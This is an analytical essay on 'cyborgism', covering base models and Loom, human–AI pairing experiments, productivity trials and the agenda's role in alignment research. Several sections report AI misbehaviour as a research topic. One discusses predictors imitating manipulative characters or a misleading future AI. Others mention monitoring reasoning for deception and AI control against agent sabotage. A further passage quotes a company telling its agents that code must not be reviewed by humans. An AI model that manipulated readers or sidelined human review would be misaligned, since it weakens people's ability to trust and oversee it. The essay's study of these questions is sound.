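Users can't retrain a tuned model, but they can ask it for more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five ways of rewording prompts on 12 topics. One rewording began by telling the model it was a poet known for "startling, unexpected imagery". All five increased variety as measured by embeddings. With the strongest rewording, the share of answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, not counting answers too unclear to classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a difference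 that could easily be due to chance. The rewordings also made many more answers unclassifiable, and nobody checked the quality of the answers.

Verbalized Sampling, proposed by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, is a more specific technique. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, rather than one joke, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. This way, the model doesn't have to give only its most typical answer. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the technique alongside remedies that only a developer can apply, such as rewarding novelty or keeping rare but good answers in the training data.

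The probabilities that Verbalized Sampling asks for may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers at once. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, OpenAI's GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2 per cent with Verbalized Sampling. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 per cent. Most of the benefit may come from the list itself, since the model can avoid repeating answers it has already written.

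West and Potts found something similar when they asked for ten random numbers in a row. All the models covered the range more evenly than when asked for one number, and three of the four larger tuned models covered it more evenly than their base models. They did this by almost never repeating a number, although real random sequences often contain repeats. Avoiding repeats is a fault in a random-number generator, but it helps someone choosing from a list, who wants different options. Tests of single random numbers therefore understate how useful tuned models can be for selection, at least for short answers that fit in a list.

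### When a better average beats variety

Tuned models are also better at most of what people ask for, and users can get it with a plain request. West and Potts found that tuned models scored higher on common benchmarks but did worse at the games. In *Cyborgism*, janus acknowledges that GPT-3's base models were not quite capable enough to be very useful for technical work such as formalising ideas.

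A simple calculation shows when variety makes up for this. If a person could score every continuation and the scores followed a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the best of N continuations would score m + s · c(N) on average, where c(N) is about 1.16 for five, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. Suppose the base model's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the tuned model's have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.

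| Continuations read | Best from the base model | Best from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The base model overtakes the tuned one at just under thirty continuations, far more than the five to ten that Loom users usually generate. If the tuned model's mean rises from 2 to 3, the base model overtakes it only after the person has read more than four hundred. The numbers are invented, but they show why progress in tuned models weakens the case for base models even if the loss of variety stays the same. The calculation also assumes that the person always recognises the best continuation, which favours the more varied model.

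In 2023, the AI Safety Camp team proposed a compromise in which a base model is used "to explore" and a tuned model "to exploit". The user generates many directions with the base model, picks the promising ones and develops them with the tuned model, which reasons better and invents fewer facts. The team explored with code-davinci-002 and refined the results with ChatGPT's version of GPT-4. They admitted that this wasn't a fair comparison of base and tuned models, because GPT-4 was also a generation newer. When the tuned model develops an odd idea, it may turn it back into a familiar one, so the user has to watch for that.

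### Whether a predictor can steer

The safety argument for base models begins with how they learn. In pre-training, a model predicts each next token of an existing text, and its loss is higher the less probability it gave to the token that came next. If that token is A 70 per cent of the time and B otherwise, forecasting 70 per cent for A gives an average loss of 0.61 nats, while forecasting 90 per cent gives 0.76. The forecast also can't change what comes next, because the text is already written. Pre-training therefore never rewards a model for distorting its predictions to steer the text. Reinforcement learning scores whole answers, so it can reward early words for their effect on later ones.

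*Cyborgism* concludes that a base model will never deliberately steer, whereas a tuned model may have preferences that are "quietly steering the process in the background". This argument is about what training rewards, so it doesn't establish what a particular network has learned. Kees and janus add that a model may give up some accuracy on the next token to work out later ones.

The attractors in *Mysteries of mode collapse* don't establish the other half of the claim, that tuned models steer. janus thought text-davinci-002 behaved more like an agent with goals than a simulator because it kept returning to the same ending. But a model can habitually end essays in a certain way without having a goal, just as a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom.

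A model that predicts text without having goals can still write as a character who has them. If a document contains a manipulative adviser, a model that predicts the text accurately will write manipulative advice, which the user then reads. This is a risk for cyborgism because its methods include consulting simulated researchers and other thinkers.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that pure predictors have their own dangers. For example, a researcher might prompt a model with the heading of a brilliant alignment paper from 2040. If AI systems will probably be writing such papers by then, the most accurate continuation is what an AI would write, and that AI might mislead its readers. A better predictor would imitate it more faithfully. This problem is most likely to arise with prompts that ask for work far beyond what people can do now, which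 are also the prompts an ambitious cyborg would most like to use.

Defenders of the simulator account reply that characters are temporary. A manipulative adviser lasts only as long as the text supports him, and the person can drop him for another branch, which may contain an honest one. A tuned model tends to produce the same assistant in every branch, with whatever slant it has, so choosing between branches can't remove the slant. Being able to drop a character is an advantage of base models, but it depends on varied output, as the argument from usefulness does, and on the person noticing the manipulation. Some slants also run through all of a base model's output because they come from its training data.

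Other critics prefer to call these systems predictors, which implies less. The AI Safety Camp team answered that "simulator" was meant to be evocative and should be judged by whether it helps people anticipate what a model will do. That is a reasonable defence of a working metaphor, but it means the metaphor can't serve as a guarantee. The safety argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one in *Cyborgism*. Base models have had no training that rewards them for steering, but a person using one still has to ask whose voice the model is imitating.

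### Which base models people can use

The strongest base models became harder to access within weeks of the founding post. In March 2023, OpenAI announced it was withdrawing code-davinci-002 from general use, and it didn't offer the base version of GPT-4 to ordinary customers. Its researcher access programme made GPT-4 base available to a limited number of people studying alignment or the risks and impact of AI. At least one practitioner could still use GPT-4 base in June 2026, when it generated two passages in coloom's first tree.

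Anyone with the hardware can run an open base model, such as Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's V3 (base weights published in December 2024) or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (July 2025). These models are more capable than the ones janus started with, but they are behind the best tuned models of late 2026.

Recent base models may also sound more like assistants than older ones do. The web has filled with chatbot answers since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and a model trained to predict web text learns to predict those too. Given a bare question, it may answer in an assistant's voice without any post-training. Jiang and colleagues mention contamination from AI-written text as a possible reason that different companies' models sound alike, but nobody has measured how much of this text reaches base models. GPT-4's base model learned mostly from text written before ChatGPT, which may partly explain its lasting appeal.

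Some of the older behaviour may survive in tuned models. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus got fairly even random numbers from text-davinci-002 by making the prompt look like a Python session. The tuned model did better with that prompt than the base model, davinci, but the trick worked much less well when janus put the same code inside a chat. janus has since reported that prompting can put newer tuned models, including Claude, into a "base model mode" in which they continue documents much as a base model would. Part of the evidence is a set of experiments that a Claude agent said it had run on another copy of itself. janus vouched for the account, but one sympathetic reader who found the observations interesting still wouldn't trust the results.

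janus's own research has meanwhile moved largely to the personalities and welfare of chat models. For most work that has to be correct, a tuned model asked for several different answers is now the more practical choice. Base models keep their clearest advantage where a person wants something unexpected and is willing to read a great deal to find it.

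## Whether human–AI pairs outperform either alone

Loom's users have offered only testimony that it helps them think. Researchers have run hundreds of controlled experiments on other ways of pairing people with AI, using classifiers, chat models and coding tools. Few if any of these involved a person steering a base model through a tree of continuations, so they provide only indirect evidence about cyborgism.

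### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right, and an AI system gets 80 right on the same questions. A similar person who can see the AI's answers and has the final say gets 72 right. Researchers call this augmentation, because the pair got 12 more answers right than the person alone. Synergy would require the pair to outperform the AI alone as well, but the pair got eight fewer answers right than the AI did.

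The pair lost those eight answers when the person overruled the AI. If they changed 20 of its answers and were right about 6, they corrected 6 errors and introduced 14. In general, let a be the share of yes-or-no questions the AI gets right, d the share on which the person overrules it, and q the share of those changes that are right. The pair's score is then

a + d(2q − 1).

Here that is 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.6 − 1), or 0.72. The pair does better than the AI only if more than half of the person's changes are right.

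Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, accept augmentation as a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But they think most people who talk about the potential of human–AI systems mean synergy, since without it one could use the better partner alone. Kees and janus want a person to steer partly for safety, so they might accept a pair that performs worse than an AI agent. They also hoped for kinds of thinking that neither partner could do alone, which augmentation by itself wouldn't show.

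### What the experiments found on average

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of score, they used Hedges' g,

g = J · (M₁ − M₂) / s,

where M₁ and M₂ are the two average scores, s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples.

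Compared with people alone, the pairs had an average g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair does better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. But compared with the better of the two partners, the pairs had an average g of −0.23, so the experiments found augmentation but no synergy on average. The second comparison is slightly biased against pairs, because the better of two noisy averages is often the one inflated by chance.

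The results for synergy varied a great deal with the task and the partners.

| Results included | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as diagnoses, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference in synergy between the two is statistically significant. The figure for creation tasks is the most encouraging for cyborgism, but it comes from only 34 results and is compatible with no synergy.

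Which partner was stronger mattered even more. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. People alone detected fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent and the pair with 69 per cent. People alone classified birds with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent and the pair with 90 per cent. These results fit the explanation, but other differences between the two tasks could also account for them.

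If the explanation is right, synergy becomes harder to achieve as models improve, unless people also get better at spotting the models' mistakes. Showing people the AI's reasons or confidence made no significant difference to synergy in these experiments.

The analysis is also limited to tasks that a person and an AI can each attempt alone. If the close coupling in cyborgism made some new kind of thinking possible, experiments of this kind would not detect it.

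Most of the AI in that analysis was older technology that sorted or predicted things. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results included a measurement of the AI alone, and excluding the most unusual experiments changed the second figure to −0.20.

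Better models have therefore not produced synergy on average, at least in published experiments. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the best of late 2026. Smaller experiments also reported larger augmentation, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

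In the newer analysis, pairs did better by both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of the experiments may explain this association. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of dividing the work, but only three of its experiments had assigned the parts in advance. The newer result is a difficulty for cyborgism's proposal to make two partners think as one mind. But Loom could also count as divided work, since the model does most of the writing and the person chooses what to keep.

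### Centaurs and cyborgs

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known field experiment on AI and professional work, and it gave "cyborg" a second meaning. The experiment randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts.

On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, such as generating ideas and segmenting a market, the consultants with AI completed 12.2 per cent more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work of over 40 per cent higher quality. On a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what a model does well and what it does badly. The experiment had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone,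 so it could test for augmentation but not for synergy.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues saw two styles among the consultants who used AI successfully. "Centaurs" did some parts of the work themselves and gave others to the model, while "cyborgs" worked with the model throughout. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), a paper on collaboration with generative AI, notes that the consultants' ideas became more alike with AI, and suggests that both styles can partly counteract this. But the experiment randomly assigned access to GPT-4 and let the consultants choose their style, so it can't show what effect either style had.

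A related study, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), examined how 244 consultants used GPT-4 on one business problem, in which they had to recommend a brand and write a memo to persuade the chief executive. The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges with the model and classed 60 per cent of the consultants as cyborgs and 14 per cent as centaurs. The remaining 27 per cent (the figures are rounded) were "self-automators", who handed over the whole job and accepted the result with few or no changes.

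*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives the example of a centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. A cyborg would be more likely to give the model the data, question its analysis, add more data and ask again.

Centaurs were the most likely to recommend the correct brand, and both centaurs and cyborgs wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. Some cyborgs asked the model to check its own work, then accepted its confident justification of a wrong answer. A persuasive memo for the wrong brand may be worse than an unpersuasive one, so the cyborgs' interwoven style seems risky where accuracy matters.

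Interweaving may not have caused the mistakes, because the consultants chose their own styles and better analysts may have preferred to do the analysis themselves. Only about 34 people worked as centaurs. To measure the effect of interweaving, researchers would have to assign styles at random and make sure people kept to them. Neither consultant study did this, and neither shows that interweaving itself improves results. If anything, the association in *AutoAnalysis* points towards dividing the work.

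The consultants were also cyborgs in a looser sense than Kees and janus intended. Candelon and colleagues say their cyborgs decided what to do but gave the model a lot of control over how to do it. In Loom, the person is supposed to control that too, by choosing the direction every few sentences. The consultants also used a tuned model, which may slant every answer the same way. The study therefore gives good reason for caution about long conversations with a chatbot, but less reason for caution about Loom.

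### Experienced programmers

People can also be wrong about whether AI is helping them. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

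Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings. The developers' misjudgement is a serious problem for cyborgism, because its evidence consists largely of practitioners' impressions of their own work. A Loom session may also feel fast and productive when it is not.

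The slowdown was measured in a narrow setting. The developers knew their code extremely well, which left less for an assistant to add, and the projects had strict quality standards. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't show that AI is useless elsewhere or that later models would slow down the same people.

METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Forty-seven new developers took an estimated 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

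METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR therefore calls the data only very weak evidence about how much the speed-up has grown. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is out of date, but METR's trials haven't produced a reliable figure to replace it.

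### When people are the slow part

Readers of *Cyborgism* used the simplest form of Amdahl's law, which assumes that the model's part takes no time at all. In the general form, f is the share of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that work becomes. The whole job then runs

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times as fast.

Suppose human judgement takes 30 per cent of the time on a job, and the rest (f = 0.7) becomes ten times faster (k = 10). The job then takes 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of its original time, so it runs 2.7 times as fast. If the rest becomes a hundred times faster, the job runs only 3.26 times as fast. However fast the model gets, the job can never run more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast.

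AI can also create new work, such as writing prompts and reading drafts that nobody uses. If this adds a share h of the original time, the formula becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k + h).

In the same example, adding 30 per cent reduces the speed-up from 2.7 to 1.5, and adding 63 per cent removes it. For a Loom user, h includes the time spent reading every rejected continuation. A pair can therefore be slower than a person alone even when the model writes almost instantly.

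A software company ran into this kind of limit after its chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for others to check and add to the shared code.

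At one company, pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of this rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and estimated that AI increased output 1.46-fold. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company was also unusual in setting no limit on spending for AI tools.

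People couldn't check the code as fast as the tools helped write it. Pull requests increased 3.1-fold but human reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewers checked rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

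So the company got past the limit by reducing the human share of the work. The measures available to He and colleagues showed no sudden fall in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss defects that take longer to appear, and they don't show whether anyone still understands the code.

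Other companies have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Cyborgism can't remove the limit by taking people out of the process, because its safety argument depends on the person making choices throughout.

The software company's results may also help explain METR's. Starting to use AI raised developers' output by about 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but only by about 12 per cent in older ones, where the change could have been due to chance. METR's first trial used large, mature projects. The gain at the software company also grew over months of use, reaching about double after nine months. Short trials may therefore underestimate tools that take practice, and janus says the same about Loom. But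 people who got more out of the tools may have used them more, so practice may not have caused the growth.

### What happened in chess

Chess is the usual example of a human–AI partnership that stopped being useful. After losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, Garry Kasparov played a match in 1998 in which both players could consult a computer. The name "centaur" for someone who works with AI comes from this kind of chess. For some years, a person with a chess program could do better than either alone.

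In *Cyborg Periods*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) used this history to argue that many fields will pass through three stages. In a human period, people clearly outperform AI. In a cyborg period, the two have different strengths, and pairs outperform both. In an AI period, the human contribution is negligible or harmful. They placed chess and Go in the AI period, and programming, visual art and trading arguably in the cyborg period. They thought some fields might go straight to the AI period and others might never reach it.

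One commenter suggested distinguishing the human, cyborg and AI periods by how someone should spend $1,000 on a project. In a human period, all of it should go to people. In a cyborg period, some should go to people and some to computing, even if the price of either changed tenfold. In an AI period, moving a single dollar from computing to people would make the result worse. This test accounts for cost, which the meta-analyses leave out. A pair can outperform an AI alone and still be a poor use of money if spending the person's share on computing would have improved the result more.

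A human–AI pair can do worse than the AI alone if the person overrules too many of the AI's correct answers. The person could avoid this by always accepting the AI's answer, but would then add nothing. Knowing when to overrule the AI gets much harder as it improves. Suppose the person catches nine in ten of its errors on yes-or-no questions. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the person can wrongly overrule up to 22.5 per cent of its correct answers before the pair does worse than the AI alone. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, that limit falls to about 0.9 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it falls to about 0.09 per cent.

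Readers of *Cyborg Periods* disagreed about whether people have become useless in chess. One cited an online discussion suggesting that pairs still beat programs at correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move. Someone replied that part of the discussion's evidence dated from 2016, and guessed that a million dollars' worth of extra computing would now help a program more than a top human partner would. Most games at this level end in draws, which makes any remaining human contribution hard to detect. The commenter who raised the question still wanted clear evidence that people add nothing, and nobody in the thread supplied it. Chess therefore shows that a pair's advantage can shrink until it is hard to detect, which is a weaker claim than people usually draw from it.

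Human–AI pairs could be valuable even if their advantage is temporary. Kulveit and Hadshar think the most important work on reducing the risk from AI may happen during cyborg periods, when pairs are more capable than people ever were alone and people can still influence events. They cite *Cyborgism* as a good example of preparing for these periods. They warn that the periods may be short and that pairs can also use their extra power badly.

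### When people set the goal

Chess has a fixed goal, checkmate, which a program can recognise without knowing anyone's preferences. In much other work, part of the task is deciding what counts as a good result. A novelist, for example, may want an ending that no program could identify without the novelist's input. On this view, people remain useful in open-ended work even when a model is better at every skill. A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* similarly said that human preferences and feedback would be valuable even with a highly capable AI that does what people want, but wasn't sure whether to call that a cyborg period or an AI period.

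There is little experimental evidence that human–AI pairs outperform either partner alone. The best evidence is a 2024 result from Vaccaro and colleagues on creation tasks, where pairs did slightly better on average than the better partner alone, but not clearly so. They suggest that creative work often combines some human insight with a lot of routine filling-in, which AI can do well. If so, both partners would have something to contribute, but the human share would shrink as models get better at the part that needs insight.

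People may do no better on open-ended tasks with a model's help than they would alone. In *Does Using ChatGPT Result in Human Cognitive Augmentation?*, Fulbright and Morrison (2024) asked 26 students how to protect a grass field from the fragments of clay targets used in shooting. The half who used an early version of ChatGPT came up with much the same mix of solutions as the others, plus some irrelevant ones, such as teaching the shooters about gun safety. The experiment was tiny and the model is now obsolete, but the result shows how a model can lead people away from the problem they were given.

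Programming is a larger test, since people usually decide what a program is for. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as written by AI rose from almost none to about 90 per cent in just over a year. Developers remained involved, but more of their work came before and after the code was written, which is very different from choosing text every few sentences.

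If people are needed because they set the goal, they could state it at the start and leave the rest to an agent. This is the main weakness of the reply as a defence of cyborgism. Close coupling has an advantage only if people discover what they want while working, by seeing drafts and reacting to them. Writers and researchers often describe their work this way, and Loom suits it well. But experiments that score everyone against a standard chosen in advance, such as the correct brand or a finished bug fix, can't measure how much it helps to change the goal along the way.

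## What cyborgism has done for alignment research

Kees and janus wanted cyborgism to speed up alignment research, but its first trial barely did. In *Cyborgism*, janus writes that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" to their alignment work, and blames the weakness of the model and the difficulty of contributing to the field at all. janus also used GPT-3 intensively for only about six months before turning to other work, a switch they later thought was largely a mistake.

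janus did use the model on alignment questions. They developed and criticised ideas in dialogues with simulated researchers, explored futures shaped by stronger AI, and drafted forum posts from outlines. GPT-3 had a knack for inventing proposals in the manner of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, with many moving parts. It became a running joke that whenever a collaborator suggested an idea, GPT-3 had already suggested it days or months earlier. janus says this was basically true.

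The joke is weaker evidence than it sounds, because janus generated so much text. If each of the model's suggestions has a one in a thousand chance of matching an idea the collaborator will have later, the chance of at least one match among 2,000 suggestions is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. A suggestion also helps only if someone recognises its value when it appears. To test this, janus would have had to mark the promising suggestions in advance and count how many turned out well.

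### The projects of 2023

Two training programmes, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, took up cyborgism in 2023. The AI Safety Camp team wanted to give the early hunches a firmer basis by working with models, recording the results, and building tools and datasets. They hoped to produce a library of prompts for fields such as fiction, philosophy and alignment, so that people who knew a field wouldn't have to spend hours trying prompts to get useful work from a model.

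That May the team published a practitioners' guide to working with base models and Loom. The guide doesn't report any use of them to make progress on an alignment problem. The team had planned an extended example about simulated characters who realise they are in a simulation, but left it out to keep the guide manageable. They linked to one member's notes instead.

The team thought models could do literature reviews and roughly manage writing up results, but could not produce new theories, theorems or experiments. They thought the method could be more useful in AI governance, where researchers have to absorb a lot of sociology, economics and international relations. They also acknowledged that a person with a base model might be considerably less productive than an agent, since the person would be the bottleneck.

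One of their ideas was a screening tool that would check each instruction a researcher gave to an AI. If the instruction seemed likely to produce agent-like behaviour, the tool would ask for confirmation, and it might alert a manager or regulator if someone persisted. But the team noticed that harmless requests from several people could still be dangerous in combination.

"Cyborgism" had also proposed giving the person more information about how the model arrived at its predictions. One suggestion was to use the "logit lens". A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the state after the last layer is converted into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion earlier. Leaving out a rescaling step, the provisional prediction after layer l is

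pₗ = softmax(W · hₗ),

where hₗ is the state after that layer, W is the matrix that turns a state into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a 40-layer model has settled on its answer by layer 10, the prediction was probably easy. A Loom that displayed this could show the user which passages the model found hard.

Kees and janus also wanted to find the hidden variables that affect a model's writing, so that a person could adjust them directly. Other researchers have since built tools of this kind. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists an interface from the research group Transluce for examining and steering a model's internal features, and a line of work on changing a model's internal activity to alter what it writes. But these researchers mostly want to understand models or correct their behaviour, rather than help a person think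 with one.

The project's best-known later tool is Pantheon, in which simulated characters comment on the user's thoughts. It fits another suggestion in "Cyborgism", that a model could help people get unstuck by surprising them, as a conversation with a colleague can.

### Which of the indirect gains can be checked

janus thinks GPT-3 was extremely helpful in indirect ways, because long sessions taught them things about language models that other researchers missed. They say this gave them the ideas for *Simulators*, their 2022 essay on base models, although GPT-3 did little to help write it. The essay's influence is easy to confirm, since cyborgism and several other research projects grew out of it. But nobody can check whether the long sessions were necessary, because another researcher might have reached the same view by thinking about how the models were trained.

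janus also says that people who spend hours with a model notice strange behaviour that others overlook. Their example is mode collapse, which other people could test once janus had described it. The tests supported some of what janus saw in one tuned model, but janus had been wrong about how OpenAI trained it. Long sessions therefore seem to be a good way to find things that need explaining, and a poor way to explain them without matched experiments.

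This kind of observation has since become more accepted in the field. The AI Safety Camp team used the term "model psychology" for studying a neural network through its behaviour. By late 2025, a review of the field by Arb Research had a section with that name, covering work on models' values, characters and oddities. This fits janus's view that such work was worth doing, but the review doesn't trace it to cyborgism.

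Their most checkable claim concerns chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. janus says that in 2020, two years before the technique became widely known, they wrote about it and why it works. A dated text can confirm who wrote it and when, and later research has confirmed that the technique works. janus adds that other heavy users of GPT-3 also knew about it early. If so, the discovery is evidence that spending a lot of time with a model is useful, but not evidence for Loom or any particular way of steering.

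Chain-of-thought is also an awkward success for an agenda meant to help alignment research more than capabilities research. Developers later trained models to reason at length in this way, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and the models' scores on hard science questions rose sharply. Safety researchers can monitor the same written reasoning for signs of deception, as long as it reflects what the model is doing. janus didn't cause either development, since other people found the technique independently. But an insight into how to get better work out of a language model is likely to help everyone who uses one.

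janus's last claim is that steering a weak model prepared them to steer stronger ones. They expected the skill to carry over because it didn't depend much on GPT-3's temporary weaknesses. Testing this would mean giving experienced Loom users and newcomers the same new model and comparing their results on a research task.

### Cyborgism in the yearly reviews

The first annual review of technical AI safety, in November 2023, put cyborgism under "Make AI solve it", its category for using AI to help make AI safe. It named janus and Kees, gave a rough guess of six people working on the agenda full-time, and listed one output, the founding post.

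*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* named the same two people and had a question mark in place of a staff estimate. It listed only one output for the year, Pantheon. The reviewers thought the agenda might help with the problem that a superintelligent AI could fool its human supervisors. Both editions listed only critiques by the agenda's proponents, although readers of the founding post had raised several objections.

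In the 2025 edition, Arb Research did not include cyborgism among the five agendas it listed under "Make AI solve it". It also left cyborgism off its lists of inactive agendas and agendas with no public output that year. This may be partly because the reviewers had begun to group work more by type of solution and less by the people who led it. They warn that leaving something out is not strong evidence that it is irrelevant. They spent only about two hours on each entry and excluded most work that people share privately.

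The field also grew over the same period. The reviews contained about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, though part of the increase came from the reviewers searching harder. An agenda with one listed output per review was becoming a smaller share of the total.

Some of the people and organisations associated with cyborgism moved towards other plans. Conjecture, where Leahy coined the word, turned to "cognitive emulation", a plan to build limited AI systems that reason in roughly human ways. Jacques Thibodeau, who commented on drafts of the founding post and gave an interview about cyborgism in 2023, is listed in the 2024 review under automated alignment research. janus has turned to chat models. In April 2026, a LessWrong post that links to "Cyborgism" presented a conversation with the research group Anima Labs about what, if anything, models experience.

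The rival plan also changed. In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to prepare for an automated alignment researcher as capable as a person. The first review estimated that the team had about 30 people and $100 million worth of computing power. By late 2025, according to Arb Research, the team had no named successor and OpenAI had no public alignment agenda. But researchers in several places continued the approach, using existing models to improve and align later ones.

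Two other agendas in the 2025 review share some of cyborgism's aims. Under "Scientist AI", researchers would build powerful models that understand the world without being agents. Like cyborgism, it favors systems without goals, but it doesn't depend on a person steering every few sentences. "AI control" instead assumes that developers will use agents, which may be working against them, and looks for ways to get useful work from those agents while preventing sabotage. Kees and janus also wanted to get useful work from AI safely, but they hoped to do it without agents.

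### The three failures its authors foresaw

Kees and janus named three ways cyborgism could fail. It could do too little for alignment research, lead its own developers to build agents, or help capabilities research as much as it helps alignment.

The public record mostly points to the first. *Cyborgism* had warned that its proponents might spend all their time building useless tools if they lost touch with the people meant to use them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a related criticism in March 2023 in *Why Not Just... Build Weak AI Tools For AI Alignment Research?* He accepts that fairly weak tools can help, as search engines do, but thinks most people who want to build them don't know alignment research well enough to see which ones would be valuable.

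Loom partly answers Wentworth, because janus built it to meet their own need. But janus first felt that need while exploring fiction with GPT-3, so Loom's usefulness for writing stories doesn't show that it removes an obstacle in alignment research. Pantheon's developers also used their own tool, and they were closer to the intended users. The evidence that either tool helps is still testimony.

One reader of *Cyborgism* applied another of Wentworth's arguments, about the "long tail" of rare cases. A car that can drive itself 95 per cent of the time still needs a driver, so most of the benefit arrives only when it can handle nearly everything. On this view, a tool that always needs a person will speed up research very little, because the person's share of the work limits the total speedup, as in Amdahl's law. Another reader agreed that autonomous agents would eventually do better, but thought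 nobody yet knew how far AI could go with a person steering. Part of Kees and janus's aim was to keep a person in that role.

The second failure, drifting into building agents, was a temptation from the start. janus's list of things to try next included collecting human feedback and training on it, although "Cyborgism" elsewhere blames that kind of training for making models more like agents. The post suggests watching for signs of the drift in everyday wording. In describing its alignment plan, OpenAI wrote that AI systems would "conceive, implement, study, and develop" better techniques. Kees and janus thought that making AI the subject of such sentences revealed an assumption that it would take over the human's role.

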